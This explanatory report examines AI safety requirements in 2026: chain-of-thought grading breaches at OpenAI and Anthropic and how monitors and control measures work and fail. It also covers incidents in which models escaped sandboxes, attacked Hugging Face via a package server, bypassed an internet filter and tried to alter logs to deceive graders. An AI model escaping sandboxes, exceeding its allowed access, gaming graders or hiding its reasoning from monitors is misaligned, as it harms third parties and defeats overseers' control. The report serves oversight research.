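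Researchers disagree about how much AI safety cases will achieve. Some think the main benefit is that writing one forces people to confront failures too rare to appear in tests. Others expect safety cases to have little effect on the least responsible companies, and would rather work on cheap precautions that a company might adopt even when it cannot show that its model is safe. More of them agree that the methods are immature. Arguments about misuse by novices seem feasible with existing techniques, but few researchers expect a convincing case for far more capable systems within the next few years.

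If a law requires only a safety case that satisfies the regulator, the regulator has great freedom to decide what is good enough, and a government that wants a model released can pressure it to accept a poor argument. Specific legal requirements are less flexible and go out of date sooner, but they make it more obvious when someone has lowered the standard.

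## Keeping chains of thought out of training rewards: a requirement that some training runs broke

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can reveal misbehaviour that the final answer conceals. For example, a model might write that it will tamper with a test, then report that its code passes. Developers therefore use monitors, usually other AI models, to read the reasoning. OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought worked far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

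Monitoring depends on a safety requirement: nothing that sets a model's reward during reinforcement learning should have access to its chain of thought. The hazard is that the model learns to write reasoning that looks good and keeps misbehaving while the monitors find nothing wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted this requirement and later found that they had accidentally broken it.

### Why graders should not see the reasoning

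The reward comes from a grader, which can be ordinary code or another AI model. Developers have some reasons to let the grader read the model's reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites experiments in which doing so improved performance and suppressed some unwanted behaviour. A developer might also face legal pressure to leave no incriminating reasoning on display. But in the same experiments, models learned to stop writing about misbehaviour and kept misbehaving. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought.

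How a model hides its reasoning probably depends on what the grader penalises. If the grader penalises certain topics, the model may use other words for them. If the grader penalises anything that looks suspicious or incomprehensible, the model may learn steganography, which means hiding information in innocent-looking text.

In the experiment that produced hidden misbehaviour, researchers deliberately trained a model against a monitor in a simplified setting until the effect appeared. This shows that graders can cause the damage, but not how much accidental exposure it takes. Researchers from several competing developers, universities and the UK AI Security Institute were worried about losing this kind of oversight, and called it "fragile" in the subtitle of their joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025).

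### How OpenAI found its breach

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen chains of thought during part of the training of models it had already released. A community news post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for "High" capability in cybersecurity, according to the company's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026).

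OpenAI shared a draft of its disclosure with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published its own assessment. The assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, explains that the graders were language models that read transcripts of the model's attempts, including its reasoning, and produced scores that fed into its reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the attempts.

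OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect this kind of grading automatically and scanned past training runs with it. The requirement had therefore gone some time without a reliable test. Weeks earlier, Redwood had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in protecting its chains of thought, and had heard that staff were putting a lot of effort into it. The staff may well have been working hard, but neither they nor Redwood could tell from that effort whether every grader complied.

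The day after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote on X that it was improving real-time detection, safeguards against accidental grading, stress tests of monitorability, and internal guidance and checks. Real-time detection is considerably better than scanning finished runs because the developer can stop a run before the model has learned much from the faulty grader.

### What OpenAI's tests could detect

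OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, and Redwood mostly agreed. There were two main pieces of evidence.

The first came from comparing graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the rewards, but the comparison was fairly coarse. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different prompts. Redwood thought such prompt changes could plausibly alter 3 percent of the scores, which would be enough to hide a 1 percent effect of seeing the reasoning.

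The second was a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can use a model's chain of thought to work out what the model is doing. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, though not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

Two weeks before the disclosure, Guan, Wang and colleagues (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026) released most of OpenAI's test datasets and the code for its metric, g-mean². In its simplest form, the metric multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent would score 0.72. If it then began missing a rare kind of misbehaviour that made up one case in a thousand, the score would drop by less than 0.001. An average like this can detect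 a general decline well, but it could easily miss a monitor's failure to catch the few cases that matter most.

Redwood described a scenario that OpenAI's published evidence does not rule out. Suppose that the model mentioned wanting power in its reasoning in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those attempts. That would be about 15 attempts per million in the whole run. (Redwood's post gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, and the monitorability score would stay the same. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

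Even then, monitors would probably catch the model if it planned a damaging action, because it would need to reason about the action. But the developer would lose an early sign that the model had the goal.

Whether such a weak signal could teach a model anything depends on the amount of training. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. If the grader scored 1.5 percent of them, and the reasoning changed 1 percent of its scores, the model would have been trained with the wrong incentive on up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thought this was plausibly more than the total training in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability deteriorates. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive.

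OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded certain properties of the reasoning, such as sounding confident. Various amounts of training failed to change these properties, and all but one of the experiments used more affected samples than the training of any released model. This is good evidence about those properties, but a habit of occasionally mentioning bad intentions might disappear much faster. Redwood wanted OpenAI to test something closer to that habit.

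Redwood's author wrote that the investigation removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he had about deploying the models because of the breach. He put the chance that the training had taught them to suppress mentions of misaligned goals or similar things at perhaps 3 percent. These are one person's judgements and rest on some trust in OpenAI. He thought the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed that the company had reported its evidence selectively. METR and Apollo Research, which both test frontier models, also reviewed the incident, but their accounts of it are hard to find.

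### Anthropic broke the same requirement more than once

Anthropic's requirement was unclear at first. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to oversight during training, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this. By December 2025, Anthropic had added a note to the Opus 4.5 system card describing "refraining from training on the model's chain of thought" as its continuing practice (Anthropic, 2025).

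Training for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, broke that practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in February 2026, reported that a technical error had let the reasoning influence the reward signal in fewer than 0.01 percent of training episodes. These episodes were concentrated late in training, and all involved a simulated user asking for long reports on topics related to misuse.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) described a much larger error in the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Reward code had access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and technical problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The February system card had therefore reported the small error in Opus 4.6 but not the large one. Whatever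 Anthropic did after finding the first error did not prevent the second from affecting Mythos.

Unlike OpenAI's monitorability score, some of Anthropic's measurements changed. In the SHADE-Arena test, researchers tell a model to carry out a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for Opus 4.6. Mythos completed the side task undetected in about 3.8 percent of transcripts with long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models.

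The errors may not have caused these changes. Anthropic suggested other causes for the result in Opus 4.6: the model had learned from the reasoning of earlier models, and it sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers. For Mythos, Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had a significant effect.

Researchers tested for hidden codes by replacing the models' reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase. Performance hardly changed, so the models were probably not storing useful information in odd word choices or punctuation. But a chain of thought can be in clear English and still leave out the most important fact, and a paraphrasing test would not reveal that omission.

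Anthropic did not rely much on monitoring the chain of thought when it argued that Mythos was safe. It wrote in its risk report that reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show whether the model is attempting something harmful. Redwood accepted that protecting the reasoning was therefore not a top priority, and did not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. But Anthropic also wrote that this and other errors in developing Mythos reflected a standard of rigour that "would be insufficient for more capable future models".

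### Following the requirement through the software

A policy against grading chains of thought has to hold in every piece of software that can affect a reward. Redwood speculated that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any of them could have exposed the reasoning to grading, and that nobody was directly responsible for checking all the environments.

A team could break this requirement by accident. Suppose it adds a grader for long reports and reuses a function that prints "the full transcript". The function includes the reasoning because somebody wrote it for a monitor, which needs it. The new grader runs without errors, its scores look sensible, and the model improves, so nothing in the results would make the team suspect a problem.

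Traceability would help here if it linked the policy to each component and to an automated test. The table illustrates how a developer might do this, but does not describe either company's system.

| Component | Derived requirement | Check before launch | How a later change could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Remove the reasoning before passing an attempt to a grader. Monitors receive it separately. | Send test attempts through in every data format in use. | A new format stores the reasoning under a different name, so the removal step misses it. |
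| Reward code | Read only the task's result and the model's answer. | Record everything the code receives. | A programmer passes in the whole attempt because it is convenient. |
| Grader model | Receive a prompt that contains no reasoning. | Search the finished prompt, after the software has filled in the template. | A team copies a monitor's prompt template. |
| Run configuration | Use only versions of graders and reward code that have passed the checks. | Compare the run's components with the test records, and refuse to start if one is missing. | Someone replaces a grader during the run. |

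One test could cover the first three rows. The software that launches the run creates dummy attempts for each environment, with a random string placed only in the reasoning. It sends them along the same path as real attempts, records exactly what each grader receives, and searches for the string. If the string turns up, the run doesn't start and the grader's owner gets a message. If not, the software saves the result with the version of every component it tested. Changing any of those components cancels the pass, so a new grader needs its own test.

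This test could miss a component that summarised the reasoning before passing it on, because the summary might leave out the string. Redwood proposed another test that could catch this by altering only the reasoning in real attempts and checking whether the reward changes. But OpenAI's graders might have passed that test even though they could see the reasoning, because seeing it made no easily measurable difference to their scores. A developer would do better to use both tests.

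Redwood also suggested that someone read 100 random samples of what the graders receive. Whether this works depends on how common the error is. If 8 percent of samples contain reasoning, the auditor has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of missing the problem. At 1.5 percent, the chance is about 22 percent, and at 0.01 percent, it is about 99 percent. An error that rare is usually confined to a few environments or one stage of training, as Anthropic's first one was, so sampling every environment and stage makes more sense than taking a larger random sample.

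Redwood estimated that one person should have needed only a few hours to notice the error in the 4.6 models, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would take a couple of person-weeks to build. Redwood admitted it was speculating about Anthropic's internal workings, and maintaining checks across many teams usually takes more work than building them. Still, the checks would be expensive compared with training a frontier model only if the estimate were too low by a very large factor.

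### Other ways for rewards to affect the reasoning

A developer could pass all these checks and still end up with a model whose reasoning is uninformative. Graders have to see a model's answers, and training on answers can also change how the model reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's criticism of Anthropic, guessed that this effect was a larger problem for Anthropic's models than the accidental exposure, because the models sometimes think in the answer itself.

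Models also learn from the transcripts of earlier models and can pick up their habits. Anthropic traced one case of this back to models whose training gave them some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. A new model could therefore inherit the effects of a breach even if its own graders never saw a chain of thought. To trace these effects, a developer would need to record which models produced each set of training data and whether those models had been affected.

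Redwood concluded that activists and company staff should not focus too much on preventing this kind of grading. That seems right insofar as meeting the requirement is not enough, but the requirement still deserves attention because a direct link from reasoning to reward is probably the easiest of these problems to find and remove.

### Nobody named as the owner

None of these accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic or Redwood names an owner for the requirement or anyone who can approve exceptions, though exceptions do arise. Anthropic disclosed that some of its supervised training data, which a model learns to imitate, had passed through filters that could see chains of thought. Selecting examples by their reasoning can also influence how a model reasons, although less directly than a reward does. There may have been good reasons to allow this, but the public report does not identify who agreed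 to it or what limits they set.

An owner would also have to decide what counts as a breach. OpenAI restated the requirement in its September 2026 practices for training runs, and a real-time detector can now raise an alarm during a run. Someone then has to choose whether to remove the grader and continue, return to a copy of the model saved before the exposure, or start again. The team running the training will usually prefer to continue, and if 1.5 percent of attempts were affected, it could plausibly argue that the damage is negligible. The approver should set the limit on affected attempts before the run, because OpenAI's investigation showed that even careful testing afterwards may not settle whether the model has learned to leave something out.

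## OpenAI's safety requirements for training runs after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI found its chain-of-thought breach by scanning old training runs. Other failures at the company in 2026 were more visible because models got out of the environments where OpenAI was training, testing or using them. A long-running model evaded its sandbox during internal use, agents under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and an agent in training reached an outside chatbot in September. After each incident, OpenAI wrote a new requirement or applied an existing one more widely.

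### A model that kept trying

OpenAI trained a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods, and around May 2026 announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company allowed staff limited, monitored use of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying. In one internal test, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's own rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then submitted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it.

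OpenAI had controls on single actions, which blocked forbidden ones and asked the user to approve sensitive ones. It had no requirement to judge what a whole sequence of actions would lead to, and its evaluations before deployment had missed this behaviour. It paused access to the model, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the entire sequence of actions and can pause the session, and then restored limited access.

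To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It did not give figures or say how many misses it would have accepted. One miss was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it had any effect. If OpenAI rated this miss as low-severity because the command failed, the rating depended partly on luck.

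When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the model may continue. Users can often recognise a false alarm quickly, but they also want the work finished, which gives them a reason to let the model continue.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July, the day it found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on isolation to keep them away from real targets. But workloads in the research environment needed software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal package server that the agents could use. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents used this server first as a message board and then as a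 route to the internet. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and copied four private code repositories.

METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. It reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thought they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. On either account, the test encouraged them to look beyond it. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

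In the earlier isolation example, a component like OpenAI's package server needed its own requirement and owner. Many workloads shared the same login to it by design. OpenAI meant the server to reduce outside access and apparently did not treat it as part of the barrier that had to withstand an attack.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- **26 May.** Agents in training reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access.
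- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
- **5 July.** The server had crashed, and responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and over two days fixed the known weaknesses. The leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was.
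- **7 July.** Cyber evaluations resumed. The next day, agents were on the internet again.

The decision of 27 June is the most instructive because people already knew which run was responsible and roughly what it was doing, but OpenAI describes no rule requiring a run to be stopped for such behaviour. The decision to restart on 7 July resembles the shuttle managers' decision to close an anomaly once technicians had repaired the tiles. OpenAI had repaired the server, but its agents would still look for another way out.

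OpenAI found cases in which a model earned a reward during training after probing or exploiting its environment. This behaviour became more common over one of the training runs behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since promised to set thresholds for misbehaviour during reinforcement learning, which would determine whether it contains a problem immediately, corrects it during the run, or corrects it before the next run.

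The incident report also lists unfinished organisational work. OpenAI said it would specify which teams must take part in responding to misaligned behaviour, and clarify who decides to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify victims and approve a restart. Owners and approvers are assigned to settle such questions, and OpenAI was still working on them in August 2026.

### The requirements of 18 August

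OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stronger requirements for research workloads and the monitoring OpenAI now required. OpenAI made these changes partly because of the Hugging Face incident and partly because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach "Critical" cyber capability. "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

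The table gives the main requirements. OpenAI did not publish a formal allocation, so the last column combines the August post with the plan in the incident report. "Inference" means running a model to produce output, which happens during training and testing as well as in products.

| Requirement | Scope | Component or team |
|---|---|---|
| **Workload isolation:** run code in stronger sandboxes | Workloads that execute model-written or other untrusted code, and software that model output could compromise | Sandboxes based on virtual machines |
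| **Network isolation:** one compromised workload or service must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks | Higher-risk and untrusted workloads | Network controls in the sandbox; separate gateways and firewalls around the cluster |
| **Continuous security testing:** keep attacking the boundaries to see whether they hold | Research environments | Security and red-team staff, with automated attacks by OpenAI's own models |
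| **Monitoring:** check behaviour for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models of Sol capability or higher | Detectors that read the model's internal activity; automated investigators; safety, security and research teams |
| **Strictest security** | Workloads involving Astra or cyber models, and all other cyber work | The isolation and network components above, in upgraded environments |
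| **Wider monitoring for Astra** | All Astra inference that uses tools | The same monitoring system |

The network requirement is the easiest of these to test because it describes a failure. Testers can take over one service, as an attacker would, and see whether they can get out. The requirement for "stronger" sandboxes is harder to test because "stronger" only compares them with the old ones.

The scope of the monitoring rule depends on "Sol capability". GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, so its capability is a reasonable minimum. But a model becomes more capable during training and could reach that level partway through a run. Someone has to choose a test that detects this and repeat it often enough. It would be simpler to monitor every large run from the beginning.

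OpenAI handled the same problem well for Astra. On 7 August, it said that it could not rule out Critical capability and was implementing stricter security controls. It also began requiring monitoring for all Astra inference with tools that day. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model met the Critical threshold. The precautions began more than three weeks before that conclusion because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the capability, rather than waiting for proof.

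The requirements also delayed work. When OpenAI published them, many workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to upgraded environments, with safety and alignment research to be moved first. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that however long it took to meet the requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is a clear public statement of a policy against waivers, but it doesn't show how OpenAI handled every request.

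OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored, and the share varies a lot between workloads. This gives a research team with a fixed budget a reason to argue that its run falls outside the monitoring requirement. The decision about whether a run is in scope should therefore belong to someone whose budget is not reduced by monitoring it.

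### Up to an hour before anyone has to pause

In the August post, OpenAI also says it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false positive. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

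OpenAI's responders have to prove that a run is safe, which is the right burden of proof. A team that is unsure, or that cannot reach the research lead, is supposed to pause. Engineers worried about the space shuttle Columbia had to prove that the orbiter was in danger.

But the two periods add up to an hour, and that hour starts when the monitor surfaces the activity, which may be after the activity happens. The alert time is also only a goal.

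The July attack shows that an hour is fast enough if the monitor detects the agents' escape from their sandbox, but too long if it detects only the attack. On 11 July, agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face at 04:35, and by 05:04 working credentials for Hugging Face's production systems were on the message board. An alert about the upload could have met its 30-minute limit and still come after the theft. But the agents had escaped much earlier. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

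The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it tested the new system. A monitor improved after an incident should catch that incident, so the replay is weaker evidence that it would catch an unfamiliar one. The replay also cannot show that people would have acted on the alert, since on 27 June they had an alert and let the run continue.

OpenAI could improve the rule by having software pause a run immediately when code reaches an outside machine, and giving people half an hour to review ambiguous reasoning in a transcript. A false alarm would then lose some training time, which is usually less harmful than an attack on another company. OpenAI took a partial step toward this in its August plan, which included work on automatically ending evaluations when nobody responds to a page.

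### The bypass of 20 September

OpenAI's rule soon had an unplanned test. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool didn't find enough, and it got around the internet filter and put questions to an outside chatbot. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* gives the times from OpenAI's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:50 | The model receives a reply from outside. |
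| 10:02 | The monitoring system issues a top-priority alert. |
| 10:05 | A person acknowledges the alert. |
| 12:34 | The run stops. |

The monitor comfortably met its target. Under the August rule, the teams should have paused the run by 10:32 unless they had shown that the alert was false. The alert was true, but the run continued for another two hours.

The run should have stopped automatically, but it did not. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Leveson and Thomas's warning about shared control applies here, because the failed automatic stop seems to have made people less sure that a stop was necessary. Requiring whoever acknowledges the alert to also confirm that the run has stopped would have removed most of the doubt.

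OpenAI's August controls also failed to meet their network requirement, that no single compromised workload or service would open a way to the internet, because one gap in the filter opened one. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should prevent this kind of access by itself, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Testers would have to check each block alone to verify that.

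OpenAI also found earlier cases of the same kind that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were. In some cases, a model had contacted an outside service but not obtained the information it was looking for, and the monitors classified this as a failed attempt at access. The requirement was to stay off the internet, so whether the model obtained the information should not have affected the rating.

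OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* dates the restart to 1 October and reports that the models were cut off from the internet. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident and planned a new run with additional alignment measures and tests.

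OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the rebuilt environment as an "offline world". The company used its strongest models to attack the environment, and they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings are a good reason to repeat the attacks with each more capable model, because passing once only shows that the barriers held against the models used in that test.

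### Giving one component the job of stopping

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and its code requests a unique identifier from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
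3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. If a monitoring system or a researcher has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

A stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the instruction. The delay comes from the engines briefly storing permissions to cope with the number of requests, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests. According to The Insider, this "fail-closed" rule already covered frontier research in November and was due to cover other research within days.

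The clearest example of allocation in OpenAI's published practice is its decision to put the stop function in the inference engines instead of telling every research team to build one into its own code. The research code is decentralised and changes often, while the inference engines have fewer and more uniform code paths. Whoever owns Control Room therefore has one mechanism to test instead of hundreds.

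Control Room would have solved only part of the September problem. It reliably carries out a decision to stop a job, and a monitor can now trigger a stop automatically. But if a job waits for a person to decide, the 35 seconds begin only after that decision. Control Room also doesn't undo anything already under way, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the research process may keep running without the model. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, the number of jobs stopped, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

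### Safety cases for training

In late September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It covers the reinforcement-learning stage only, leaving out a model's use inside and outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises its recommended practices, many of which correspond to something that had recently gone wrong:

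- **Rewards for cheating.** Developers should clean up training tasks with AI agents and manual review, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit the test environment.
- **Exposed reasoning.** Automated graders should not see the chain of thought.
- **Overlooked services.** Red teams should attack every service that a model could touch during training, including a stored copy of the internet. They should use versions of the model saved during frontier runs, after a safety analysis.
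- **Altered records.** Developers should keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can edit. In the July investigation, OpenAI had found models trying to erase or change their logs to deceive graders, although the attempts it saw did not affect the logs that mattered.
- **Slow stops.** A live monitor should miss as little as possible, page an on-call person and automatically pause the run before it leads to harm.

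Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set blocking thresholds. A blocking threshold turns a measurement into a requirement, because the run cannot go ahead once the result passes the limit. For instance, a developer could stop a run if the model mentions being tested in more than 2 percent of its safety tests. That figure is invented, and a real one would be difficult to choose because a strict limit could reward a model that recognises tests but has learned not to say so.

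OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each level of capability brings new complexity. It describes the practices as its current best thinking and says it is working on a framework to codify them. This status is reasonable for new ideas, but it means that a researcher who skips a "best practice" has not necessarily broken a rule.

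In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was not sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought they would put the field "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented "the real versions" of them. That condition matters because OpenAI had a sensible timing rule in August and did not follow it on 20 September. Mowshowitz also praised the company for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra and being open about it.

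By November the aspiration had become a requirement for some research, a large step in six weeks. According to Raj, every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must now link to an approved safety case. This could make researchers argue in advance that their run is safe, to somebody who can refuse it. It could also produce hundreds of near-identical documents that a busy reviewer approves, which is what Haddon-Cave meant by "paper safety". Software can easily check that a job has a link, but not that the linked argument is sound.

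### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, places training in the first of three stages. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, other people and organisations can use them. A model needs a safety review before it can advance to the next stage.

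During training, OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, so it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. Later, the model needs wider access to be useful, and OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. IT之家 reports that employees may let a model use the wider internet, Slack and internal code.

The most testable requirement in the document is that frontier training should have no live internet access. This is stricter than the August plan, which let some research workloads fetch live pages, case by case. A complete ban is easier to check than a filter that permits some traffic, because any reply from outside means the ban has failed. A filter has to distinguish good requests from bad ones, and each exception is another possible gap.

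However, the ban makes the next review more important. A model trained without live access may first receive it in internal deployment, and the case of the long-running model showed that evaluations can miss behavior that appears at that stage. The reviewers therefore need evidence of how the model behaves with the access it is about to get, and a clean record in an offline environment cannot provide it.

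At each stage, OpenAI requires the combined protections to be sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. It does not define "sufficient", and says only that its internal advisory group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a board committee.

### Which requirements an outsider could check

The next table compares the requirements with two fields in the lift record, using OpenAI's statements and press accounts of them from August to November 2026.

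| Requirement | Published acceptance criterion | Published owner |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate workloads | None beyond "stronger" isolation | None |
| Keep frontier training off the live internet | No live access; no stated number of test attempts | None |
| Test security continuously | No pass mark | None; security and red-team staff take part |
| Detect misbehaviour | Alert within 30 minutes, as a goal; no minimum detection rate | None |
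| Pause after a critical alert | Within 30 minutes, unless responders show it is false | Three teams jointly |
| Stop a job through Control Room | 35 seconds from the instruction | None |
| Block runs over awareness of testing | Thresholds recommended, without values | None |
| Link agent research to a safety case | The case has approval; no stated standard | No named approver |
| Pass a review before the next stage | Protections are "sufficient" | Committees may take part |

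The numbers in OpenAI's requirements all concern speed. An outsider could use them, along with OpenAI's own report, to show that the company was late on 20 September. No comparable number limits how much a monitor may miss. A monitor that caught only half of all escapes, each within a minute, would still satisfy the timing rule for the ones it caught.

OpenAI does not name an individual owner for any of the requirements. It may well have assigned owners internally, and it has some reason not to publish the names of staff who guard valuable systems, but it could still publish their job titles. Naming "the safety, security and research teams" is a weak substitute because the research team has an interest in the run continuing, and the rule does not specify which team prevails if they disagree.

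Outsiders depend heavily on OpenAI to tell them when a requirement has failed, and the company has sometimes been slow to tell even those affected. According to Mediafax, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A deadline for notifying victims would have been an obvious requirement to add. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page now lists a framework for investigating and disclosing misalignment, with six initial reports.

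ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". The article also describes OpenAI's plans for outside assessment. METR will carry out two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that follow training. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training.

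Depending on what they need, assessors can get model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, and can talk to staff. This is much better access than readers of a system card have. For example, METR could measure how many planted escapes the monitor misses, which would provide the detection rate that OpenAI has not published. But finding a weakness does not give assessors the power to stop the run.

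### Limits that depend on monitoring

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, and the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

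This puts the requirement before the more capable model, which is the right order. It also responds to OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to monitor. A usable version might say that no developer shall train a model beyond capability level X until its monitors catch Y percent of the misbehaviour in test Z. Someone would then have to specify X, Y and Z.

For X, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each word or word fragment that actually comes next, over N of them, then

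perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better predictions lower perplexity. It takes little compute to measure, and it usually falls smoothly as models improve, so a developer can often forecast when a training run will reach a given value.

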